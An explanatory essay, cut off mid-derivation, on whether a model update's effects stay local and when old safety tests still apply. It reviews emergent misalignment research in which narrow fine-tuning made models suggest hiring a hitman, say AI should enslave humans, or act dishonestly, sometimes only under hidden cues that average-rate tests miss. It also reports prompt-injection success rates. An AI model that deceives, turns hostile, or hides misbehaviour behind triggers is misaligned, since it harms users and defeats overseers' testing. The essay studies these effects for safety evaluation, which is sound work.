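# When can a model update's effects be argued to be local?

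## What it means to call a model update's effects local

A model update is any change to a deployed model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs. Developers can fine-tune the model (train it further on a chosen dataset), run more reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs over others) or edit particular weights directly. An update's effects are local if the model's behaviour changes on the inputs or task the developer meant to alter, and any changes elsewhere stay below a stated limit. If behaviour also changes on inputs unrelated to the update's training data, the update has caused a broad shift.

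Whether an update's effects are local determines how much safety testing a developer has to repeat. If they are local, most test results from the previous, fully evaluated version still apply to the updated one. The developer can then do a scoped re-evaluation, repeating only the tests that the update could have affected. If the effects are broad, the developer can't rely on the old results to describe the updated model.

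### Updates, safety cases and change impact analysis

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models and how one update went wrong. In the year after launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to it. For each, the company ran new post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, and combined many minor adjustments that it had first tested separately. It expected the update of April 25, 2025 to be fairly subtle, but the model became noticeably more sycophantic, with replies that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Offline tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It began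 to withdraw the update three days later. Its early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, had together caused the sycophancy.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) separates model-layer changes, such as further post-training, from system-layer changes, such as a new system prompt, classifier or routing policy, and from surface-layer changes, such as differences between a chatbot and the same model's API. An argument that a weight change has local effects covers only the model layer. A developer who also rewrites the system prompt in the same release needs a separate argument for that change.

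Test results usually serve as evidence in a larger argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such a case into claims (for instance, that a model cannot perform some harmful task), evidence (such as test results) and arguments that link the two. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), the top claim is that an assistant does not raise a certain risk above a threshold. One of the many claims that support it is that the model's behaviour in the evaluation represents its behaviour in deployment. An update can undermine a claim like that without changing any document in the case.

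Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, treat a safety case as four interdependent elements (requirements, evidence, argument and context) and observe that one change can require many others, which they call a ripple effect. They ask engineers to justify their response, whether they do nothing, revise everything or choose something in between. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, explain that old evidence can fail because it may reflect development artefacts or assumptions that no longer apply.

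Change impact analysis is the procedure for tracing how a change's effects spread. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) defines it as "identifying the potential consequences of a change in a system" or estimating what else must change. The paper quotes the standard IEC 61508, under which the analysis must determine both the affected software modules and "which earlier safety lifecycle activities shall be repeated". At the company studied, which makes industrial control systems, developers fill in a form for each change that lists the modified files and the tests to run again. One senior developer said that the indirectly affected tests were the hard ones to find. Some of this work can be automated. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm, *GSN-IA*, that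 follows the recorded dependencies from a changed component into the safety case and marks each element for revision, rechecking or reuse. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review, found that such methods tend to flag more elements than a change affects.

All of this assumes that an engineer can trace dependencies. For example, a braking module that never calls the radio module is safe from a change to the radio. Large neural networks lack this separation, since any weight may contribute to any output. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety arguments built on traceability or on an understanding of components do not fully apply to these networks.

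Still, it is reasonable to want to re-evaluate only what an update affects. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that developers need not start an evaluation over for every release, because an update reopens only the steps whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Task definitions and scoring procedures can usually carry over, but claims about a model's outputs require new evidence when the model has changed materially. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register that lists what each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change invalidates evidence in proportion to its reach, but notes that the scheme has not yet been validated empirically. Neither proposal settles how to determine the reach of a weight update.

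### LoRA, KL divergence and representations

Developers who argue that an update's reach is short usually point to some measurable feature of the update, and three technical ideas recur.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a language model, which stores most of its weights in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the new matrix is W + BA. The rank is the inner dimension that B and A share. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers in it, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536. A low-rank change has a simple structure, but it can still be large and alter every entry of W.

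Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the updated model gives token i probability pᵢ and the previous model gives it qᵢ, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), in units called nats. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If the previous model split its probability evenly between two continuations and the updated model splits it 60 to 40, the divergence is about 0.02 nats. Swapping the two models or choosing different inputs generally changes the result.

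A representation is the vector of activations (intermediate numbers) that a model computes for an input at a given layer. Researchers record these vectors before and after an update, on inputs that the update's training did not include, and measure how much the vectors changed.

### The claim stated exactly

Call the previous model M₀, the updated model M₁ and the update's training domain D. A behaviour b is a yes-or-no property of a reply, such as "gives instructions for a weapon" or "refuses the request". Let Q be a distribution of inputs outside D, and let r(b, M, Q) be the rate of b: the probability that model M shows b on an input drawn from Q. The claim that the update's effects are local is then

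$$|\,r(b, M_1, Q) - r(b, M_0, Q)\,| \le \varepsilon_b \quad \text{for every listed behaviour } b \text{ and every listed } Q,$$

where ε_b is the limit that the developer has set for b.

The closest precedent is model editing, the practice of changing single facts or judgments in a trained model. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) counts an editing method as local if the KL divergence between the old and the edited model, averaged over unrelated samples, is small. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, defines locality as the expected agreement between the two models on out-of-scope inputs, and notes that researchers generally fix the range of those inputs beforehand. The measure that *CounterMoral* (2026) starts from uses ten neighbouring prompts for each edit.

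Two versions of a model can show a behaviour at the same rate but on different requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of requests on which two versions of a system choose different outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a person. Suppose the previous model refuses 5% of requests and the updated model refuses a different 5%. The refusal rate is unchanged, but the drift is 10%. The rate of any one outcome cannot change by more than the drift, so a developer who finds a drift of 1% knows that the refusal rate has changed by at most one percentage point on those requests. As *RADE* acknowledges, the statistic misses changes in the content of answers when both versions answer. Much of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025 was a change of this kind.

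How much the formula is worth depends on the list of behaviours, the limit on how much each may change, and the boundary of D. OpenAI's tests raised no alarm about sycophancy because sycophancy was not on the list. A limit of 0.1 percentage points permits a hundredfold rise in a behaviour that the previous model showed once in 100,000 replies. The limit must also apply to falls, which can do as much harm as rises. In a sample change report in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), fine-tuning cuts the rate at which a model recommends urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Whether such a fall counts against locality depends on the boundary of D. If the update was meant to change medical advice, the fall lies inside D and the locality claim does not cover it.

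Limits on individual updates also add up. If each of ten successive updates moves a rate by at most 0.1 points relative to the version before it, the final rate may differ by a full point from that of the model the developer fully tested. Similarly, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that the probability of a safety violation somewhere in a series of updates can be as high as the sum of the bounds for the individual updates. Each update should therefore be compared with the fully tested version.

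*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) measured the effects of single updates in models that adjust their weights while they generate text. It copied a model just before an update, then let one copy keep the update and made the other discard it, so any later difference between them was due to that update. On average, the copy that kept the update was better at predicting the text used to compute it, but worse at predicting the next, unrelated passage.

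### Averages, classes and all inputs

Calling an update local can mean claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the average rate of b across a test set has moved by less than the limit. Ordinary testing can support this claim, but an average can hide a concentrated change. Suppose one input in a thousand contains a trigger, a feature that switches on an otherwise absent behaviour, and the updated model shows b on every such input. The average rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, although the rate on inputs with the trigger rises from 0% to 100%.

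A stronger, class-wide claim is that the probability of b has changed by less than the limit for every input in a stated class, such as all medical questions of up to 100 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, so no one can check such a class by trying every member unless it is very narrow. Wider classes need a mathematical argument about the model. A universal claim covers every possible input, including nonsense strings and prompts that an attacker has optimised. It is hard even to state for an update that has any effect, because some prompts mix the trained task with other material, and where D ends is then a matter of opinion.

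The formula covers each of these, since a rate over Q is an average of the rates on single inputs. If the list of distributions contains only the one the developer tested, the formula expresses the average claim. If it contains every distribution over a class, including those that put all their weight on one input, the formula expresses the class-wide claim. How strong a claim a safety case needs depends largely on who picks the inputs. An average is informative for ordinary users, who draw from something like Q, but a good average offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the worst input.

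### Weights, inputs, behaviours and representations

"Local" can also describe four different things. Under the definition above, an update's effects are local if behaviour stays the same on inputs outside D. Developers often have evidence about one of the other three.

An update can be local in weights and still change everything the model does. For example, adding a large constant to the one weight that sets the baseline probability of the word "Sorry" could affect every reply. Conversely, reordering the neurons within a layer, with the next layer's weights reordered to match, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. The size of a change in weights therefore has to be measured separately from the size of its effect on behaviour. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) accounts for this by weighting each change by the Fisher matrix, which reflects how strongly small movements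 in each direction alter the model's output probabilities.

An update is local in behaviours if it changes only the targeted behaviour, whatever the input. For example, an update that makes replies shorter may change length on every topic and little else, which makes it local in behaviours but not in inputs. Conversely, fine-tuning on tax questions might change accuracy, tone and refusals, but only when the user asks about tax.

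"Local" can also describe where a model's representations change. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that "locality is universal", meaning that fine-tuning changes a model's early layers little and its later layers more. This happened in 189 of 190 training runs. This pattern does not show which inputs or behaviours stay the same. If only the last layer changes, the representations at every earlier layer are identical, but the replies may be quite different.

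### What a clean test run can establish

Testing alone can nearly settle an average claim about common behaviours, but not about rare ones, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a developer runs the updated model through 3,000 independent trials and sees no failure of a certain kind. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance is 5%, which is p ≈ 0.000998, or about 0.1%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound for n trials without a failure is close to 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. It is familiar in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants and warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no events were detected.

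If the previous model also passed 3,000 trials without a failure, the two scores would be identical, but the previous model's failure rate could still be 1 in 100,000 and the updated model's 1 in 5,000. A model that fails on average once in 5,000 trials has about a 55% chance of passing 3,000 without a failure. In a service with ten million conversations a day, that increase would mean 2,000 failures a day instead of 100. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Lowering it to 1 in a million would take about three million.

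*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates when clean results stop being useful evidence. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public set of harmful requests, a run that finds no harm is about 14 times less likely if the true harm rate is 1% than if it is 0.5%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. The same result is 0.77 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it should hardly change a reasonable opinion about which rate is true. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are informative about a set of propositions that can be computed, and that rare, catastrophic harms mostly fall outside it.

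The 3/n bound also has conditions that a regression suite can easily violate. The trials must be independent, and 3,000 rewordings of thirty prompts are not 3,000 independent trials. The bound applies only to the distribution the trials came from. If a developer adjusts the update until the suite passes, the suite has become part of the training process, and *Who Improves the Robot?* calls for fresh evidence or a statistical correction in that case. *RADE* recommends that developers run a fresh set of shifted inputs alongside the persistent set for each update.

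### The argument from a feature of the update

Since a modest number of tests cannot exclude rare failures, developers who want to skip tests need some other reason to trust the old results. Their argument generally has this form:

1. The update has feature F.
2. Updates with feature F change behaviour little outside their training domain.
3. The old safety evidence concerns only what lies outside that domain.

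The old evidence therefore still holds. F may be a low-rank or small change in weights, a KL divergence below some bound, representations that have barely moved on held-out inputs, or a resemblance to earlier updates that turned out to be harmless.

Premise 1 is rarely in doubt, because the developer can read the rank from the training configuration or compute the divergence in an afternoon. Premise 3 takes more care. If an update is trained on tax questions, old tests of whether the model refuses to help with weapons fall outside the domain, but old tests of financial advice fall inside it, so the developer has to rerun them. Traits such as honesty or sycophancy aren't tied to a topic, so tests of them fall partly inside the domain and partly outside it. Still, a developer can sort the old test sets, and a reviewer can check the sorting.

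The dispute is mainly about premise 2. It generalises to updates that nobody has made yet, and its support is either a theorem or a record of past cases. That support has to be strong enough for the conclusion drawn from it. For example, an average result on a few benchmarks does not justify a conclusion about refusals under attack for the whole class of updates. A single update that has the feature but shifts behaviour broadly refutes the premise as a rule without exceptions. The developer can then claim only that such updates seldom shift behaviour broadly, and must support this with a count of cases and a reason to think the new update resembles them. Such counterexamples are realistic, because narrow training sometimes causes emergent misalignment, a broad shift toward harmful or deceptive behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) cites the case of a model that researchers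 trained only on code with security vulnerabilities.

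## Narrow training that changed behaviour broadly

The best-documented case of a narrow update with a broad effect is an experiment with vulnerable code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with code without mentioning security, and the assistant replies with vulnerable code, without comment or warning. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, whereas the original model rarely did.

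The team then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code. One was about what it would do as ruler of the world, another came from a bored user, and another from a user who had had enough of her husband. The fine-tuned model sometimes suggested hiring a hitman, told the bored user to look for expired medicines, or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had GPT-4o rate every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. They discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and classed the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The fine-tuned version gave them about 20% of the time, and GPT-4.1, a newer model given the same fine-tuning, about 50% of the time.

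GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers (b) rose by about 20 percentage points on the eight questions (Q), which no developer would have placed in the training domain. That increase exceeds any plausible limit ε_b.

Fine-tuning on insecure code also changed the results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and made the models more willing to deceive. But they usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a developer who reran only the refusal tests would have seen little to worry about. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) similarly reproduced emergent misalignment with bad financial advice and found that the eight questions revealed the change, while StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, gave no strong signal.

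Betley and colleagues cite work by other groups in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They also tested whether post-training caused the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, before it had received any. That model answers everything with code, so they put the eight questions inside a web application template. The model gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. The team advises caution about the exact numbers because misaligned answers are hard to distinguish from insecure code in this format.

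### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with three others. One was trained in a very similar way, but with secure code as the answer. It did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not in itself the cause. Another was trained to stop refusing harmful requests. It complied with them but did not show the same spread of hostile and deceptive answers, so emergent misalignment is more than a loss of refusals.

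The most informative control kept the assistant's insecure code but changed the user's request. In this "educational" dataset, the user explicitly asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The model trained on it did not become misaligned in the same way. The researchers concluded that the intent suggested by the training examples matters more than their content. Hiding a vulnerability from a user who wanted working code suggests malice in a way that writing it on request does not.

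That control was later found to produce misalignment under some prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and asked the eight questions again. With the plain questions, misalignment was close to zero, as before. They then wrapped each question in text that resembled the training data, with a remark about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate. With this wrapper, an average of 7.1% of answers were misaligned across seven training runs. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapper. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect (0.3%), so it may depend on the model.

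### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaves only when a particular trigger, such as a specific word, appears in the user's message. A tester who doesn't know the trigger sees an ordinary model. Because the change is concentrated in messages that contain the trigger, an average rate can hide it.

The researchers planted that trigger on purpose, but triggers can also form by accident. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences that GPT-4o had generated under an instruction to be evil and misaligned. They removed the instruction from the training data, leaving only numbers, with 666 and 911 among the frequent ones. The trained model gave most of its misaligned answers when a question had the same format as the training data, with a few numbers at the start and a request for a short comma-separated list at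 the end. Training on sequences generated without the evil instruction produced almost no misalignment in any format. When the team asked the insecure-code models to write their answers as Python strings, misalignment rose in all of them, including some that had seemed unaffected.

Dubiński and colleagues examined how such cues arise when only part of the data is harmful, which is more likely in practice. They wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was normal, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA matched the original GPT-4o's.

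The same happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions, with and without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) to format answers as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the training data | Model | Plain questions | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
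| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Only the last column would alert a developer, and nobody would think to run that test without knowing that the data contained insecure code. Some misalignment remained under the coding prompt even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data.

Two repairs helped only in part. The first was to train GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful examples. This brought misalignment close to zero on the plain questions, but with the coding prompt it was still about ten times higher, at 0.41%, and the bad answers were concentrated on two of the eight questions. The second was inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt during training that makes the unwanted behaviour look requested. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt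 "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without a system prompt, the inoculated model behaved much better than an uninoculated one, but it became misaligned again under several harmless prompts, including an instruction to be truth-seeking. Those prompts did not misalign the unmodified GPT-4.1 or a model trained on secure code.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had generated itself under an inoculation prompt. Misalignment under that exact prompt was about 12%, compared with about 22% when the wrong answers came from another model, and it disappeared under prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt. In the same tests, training Qwen3-32B on its own outputs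 did not substantially reduce misalignment.

### Training data that looks harmless

The datasets discussed so far all contain something a careful reviewer could object to, but a dataset with no harmful examples can also cause broad shifts, so screening the training data cannot replace testing. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model only to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

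This case is useful for the question of locality because the model isn't misaligned in any ordinary sense. Most safety tests check for harmful or deceptive answers, and a model with an update like this one could pass them all while giving wrong answers about recent history, medicine or law. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* concludes that such effects can be strange and hard to predict from the training set alone.

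*Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* also introduces a dataset of 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact is harmless, and together they do not uniquely identify him. The paper reports that a model fine-tuned on them took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues describe a version in which the 90 facts are mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, so they make up about 3% of the data. The questions about these facts all ask for the answer in the same unusual format. The model acts as Hitler when a prompt asks for that format, but otherwise calls itself ChatGPT and behaves normally.

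Dubiński and colleagues tried inoculation here too, with the training prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It largely suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs when there was no system prompt. But with the training prompt present, the models claimed to be Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% for models that had no inoculation. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at substantial rates. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to that one revived it. The researchers present the two outcomes as a range of possibilities rather than a dependable pattern.

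Someone screening the 90 facts one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the information that matters is in their combination. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset, first described by Anders Woodruff in 2025, in which the assistant states unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset also produces some emergent misalignment.

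### A training component that Anthropic removed

In each of these experiments the researchers chose the data to see what would happen, but Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 28, 2026) reports a case from commercial development. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, had received training focused on business skills and on robustness against other AI agents that try to exploit it. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed the training for Opus 4.8.

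The removal had drawbacks, which the card discusses in connection with Vending-Bench 2. In this test, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Opus 4.8 did not repeat Opus 4.7's misaligned behaviour, but it was easier to scam, negotiated worse with other agents and earned much less. Anthropic writes that it is working on training that would restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

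Opus 4.8 also differed in its resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file to make the model follow them instead of the user's. The figures below are for the models in thinking mode, and the attacks were run without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, final balance at maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
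| Vending-Bench 2, final balance at high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Successful injections in coding, single attempt | 2.34% | 7.03% |
| Successful injections in computer use, single attempt | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Successful injections in browser use, all attempts | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Anthropic does not attribute Opus 4.8's weaker results in coding and computer use to the missing robustness training. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 in the browser test, but the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, so the test favoured the newer model. Opus 4.8 also did better on most measures of honesty, and one test showed a tenfold reduction in overconfidence. The two models differ in many ways besides the removed component, so none of these changes can be confidently attributed to its removal. Anthropic offers an explanation only for the business results and the disappearance of the earlier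 misbehaviour.

Anthropic publishes no experiment that adds or removes the component while holding everything else fixed, and it does not say how broad the dishonesty was. If Opus 4.7 was dishonest mainly when it negotiated or ran a business, the change lay inside the training domain and doesn't strictly count against locality. The case is therefore weaker evidence of breadth than the insecure-code experiment. It does show that a component with a legitimate commercial purpose can worsen a trait the developer cares about, and that the developer may find out only by observing the model's behaviour.

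### The persona account

According to the leading explanation of emergent misalignment, a language model already has internal features for kinds of character, such as a malicious or a careless one, before the update. Training on insecure code makes vulnerable code more probable. It can do this by teaching a narrow habit of inserting vulnerabilities when writing code, or by strengthening the feature for a malicious character. That feature also influences answers about marriage, money and politics, so strengthening it changes those answers too.

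This can be put in terms of representations. Let h(x) be the model's representation of an input x at some layer, and let v be a vector of length one that points in the direction of the malicious character. The strength of that character on input x is then the inner product h(x)·v. Suppose the update adds the same multiple of v to the activations for every input, so that

$$h'(x) = h(x) + \alpha v.$$

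The strength of the character now rises by α on every input, whatever the topic. Real updates are more complicated, but the formula shows how training on one topic could change behaviour on all of them.

The best evidence for this account comes from experiments that change a model's activations. Betley and colleagues summarise several such studies. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features. They found that training on tasks such as insecure code strengthened a feature they called a "toxic persona", which was active on inputs unrelated to coding. In *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues obtained a direction for a trait by comparing a model's activations under an evil system prompt and a kind one. They could raise or lower emergent misalignment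 by adding or subtracting that direction, either during training or afterwards. In *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets had very similar misalignment directions. Such interventions are stronger evidence than correlation because removing the direction reduces misalignment.

The account also fits the controls. Code written for a security class has an innocent explanation, so training on it should do less to strengthen a malicious character. The account fits the effect of model size too. In the supplementary notes to the paper on insecure code, Betley and colleagues report more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. They argue that inferring a malicious intention behind the training data takes relatively advanced reasoning, which they would not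 expect of weak models.

A single persona present on all inputs does not explain the cues, however. If the update added the same α everywhere, training on the recipes with poisoned fish would have produced misaligned answers about road trips as well as fishing trips. Dubiński and colleagues propose instead that models learn conditional personas, which appear when a prompt resembles the training data. In the formula, α becomes a function α(x) that is close to zero for most inputs and large for inputs with the right cue. A scoped re-evaluation that asks a few dozen unrelated questions will expose the shift if α is constant, but may miss it entirely if α depends on the input.

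### A deflationary account

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which a developer could have anticipated from the training data. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 prompts from real users. Using activations from each model before the harmful training, they measured a prompt's distance from the training data as one minus the cosine of the angle between its activations and the average for the training prompts. Prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers after training. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Before the harmful training, the correlation was −0.07.

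Results from Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, challenge the idea of a shared misalignment direction. Training on medical advice and on financial advice produced similar directions, with a cosine of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations reduced its share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same cut misalignment by about half on average. This suggests that much of the similarity between directions in earlier work came from the datasets' shared format.

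Their argument against the persona reading is less conclusive. They told models to act evil, either in a system prompt or through examples, and found that a prompt's distance from the training data didn't predict how harmful the answers were. From this they infer that fine-tuning does something other than switch on an evil persona. But the correlation under the evil system prompt, −0.08 on average, ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across models. An instruction that applies to every prompt should also have effects that don't depend on the topic. The results count against a single persona that is equally active everywhere, but they are compatible with one that becomes stronger as a prompt gets closer to the training data, which is roughly what Dubiński and colleagues describe.

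The distance result is somewhat encouraging for a developer because it suggests that harm declines in an orderly way as prompts get further from the training data. But a locality claim needs a limit on the harm, and a rank correlation can only predict which prompts will be worse, not how bad any of them will be. The correlations also come from averages over bins of up to 20 prompts, which hide differences between single prompts that can be large. When the team added a random token to the end of a question, which barely changes its meaning, the harmfulness score could vary by more than 50 points out of 100, and distance did not predict the variation. The researchers did better with a direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on the 822 prompts, but a developer could use this approach only after testing the updated model on hundreds of prompts.

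### How robust the effect is

Rao and colleagues studied how easily a model can move in and out of misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on risky advice again. The first results suggested that misalignment was extremely shallow, because about 40 safe examples realigned the model and it stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed.

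Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to a similar length, the rapid and lasting realignment largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. They conclude that both misalignment and its reversal are highly sensitive to superficial features of the data, and that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers claimed. They also found no consistent link between behaviour and the sudden internal changes that earlier work had reported.

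This is a fair warning about the experiments, but it applies to only one model. It mainly undermines the comforting result that a little good data repairs the damage. Rao and colleagues did reproduce the misalignment itself. If a property as trivial as answer length can decide whether an update has broad effects, a developer has even less reason to trust a judgement based on the topic of the training data.

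Misalignment rates are also lower than the headline figures suggest. Betley and colleagues see more misalignment in large OpenAI models than in smaller open ones, and very little in GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues report a rate of 4.48% in Olmo-3.1-32B after training on bad medical advice, roughly a tenth of the highest rates in other studies. The eight questions were chosen to give a model room to misbehave, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Most of the datasets are at least partly synthetic. Training on wrong answers written by people has also caused broad misalignment, but those models gave incoherent replies too, which users would notice.

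Whether these rates are low depends on how much of an increase a developer allows. A developer who allows a harmful behaviour to rise by 0.1 percentage points would reject an update that raised it by 4.48 points, and even the 0.41% that remained after 10,000 helpful examples is about four times that limit. The criticism matters much more for how common and severe emergent misalignment is than for whether an update with narrow training data can be assumed to be local.

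### What narrow data still shows

The assumption that narrow data has a narrow effect uses the previous section's argument, with "the training data covers one topic" as the feature F. The second premise, that updates with this feature change behaviour little elsewhere, is false as a general rule, because training on insecure code, on bird names and on poisoned recipes each changed behaviour broadly. Knowing the topic of the training data is therefore not enough to show that old test results still apply to the new model.

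The experiments don't show that most updates have broad effects. Several of the controls were also narrow updates, and their effects looked local. Training on secure code left the models near zero on the eight questions, even under prompts that resembled the training data, and so did training on number sequences from an unmodified GPT-4o. Broad shifts could be very rare among ordinary commercial updates. These studies can't be used to estimate how common they are, because researchers who study emergent misalignment pick data they expect to be interesting rather than a representative sample of updates.

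The controls are also weaker evidence of locality than they look. In many of these experiments, a model gave 100 answers to each of the eight questions. If none of the 800 answers is misaligned, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the misalignment rate at about 0.4%, but that bound doesn't apply to prompts with an untested cue. In commercial training, any harmful examples that slip through are usually diluted with a large amount of good data. Dubiński and colleagues found models trained on such mixtures that looked aligned until the prompt resembled the harmful examples. A developer may well be right to expect an update to be local, but a clean result on unrelated questions is also consistent with effects that appear only in response to a cue.

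## Small and low-rank weight changes as a ground

If the topic of the training data cannot guarantee a local effect, a developer can look at the weights instead. A model that differs from its predecessor in a tiny share of its weights, or by a tiny amount in all of them, ought to behave almost as its predecessor did. In the argument set out earlier, feature F becomes a small number of trained parameters, or a weight change with a low rank or a small norm. The usual norm is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in a matrix. An auditor can compute all of these from two files of weights without running either model, so this ground takes little compute to check.

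The intuition is partly sound, because a network's outputs vary continuously with its weights, so a small enough weight change has only a small effect on the output for any given input. The next section covers methods meant to calculate how small the change must be. The number of parameters changed and the rank of the change can't settle this, because neither measures the size of the change.

### A rank-1 change and the inputs it affects

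The lowest rank that a change can have is 1. Such a change to a weight matrix W has the form

$$W' = W + s\,u\,v^{\mathsf T},$$

where u and v are vectors of length one and s sets the size of the change. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, u and v together contain 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% of the matrix's 16.8 million. The layer multiplies its matrix by the activation vector a that reaches it, so the layer's output changes by

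$$s\,(v\cdot a)\,u.$$

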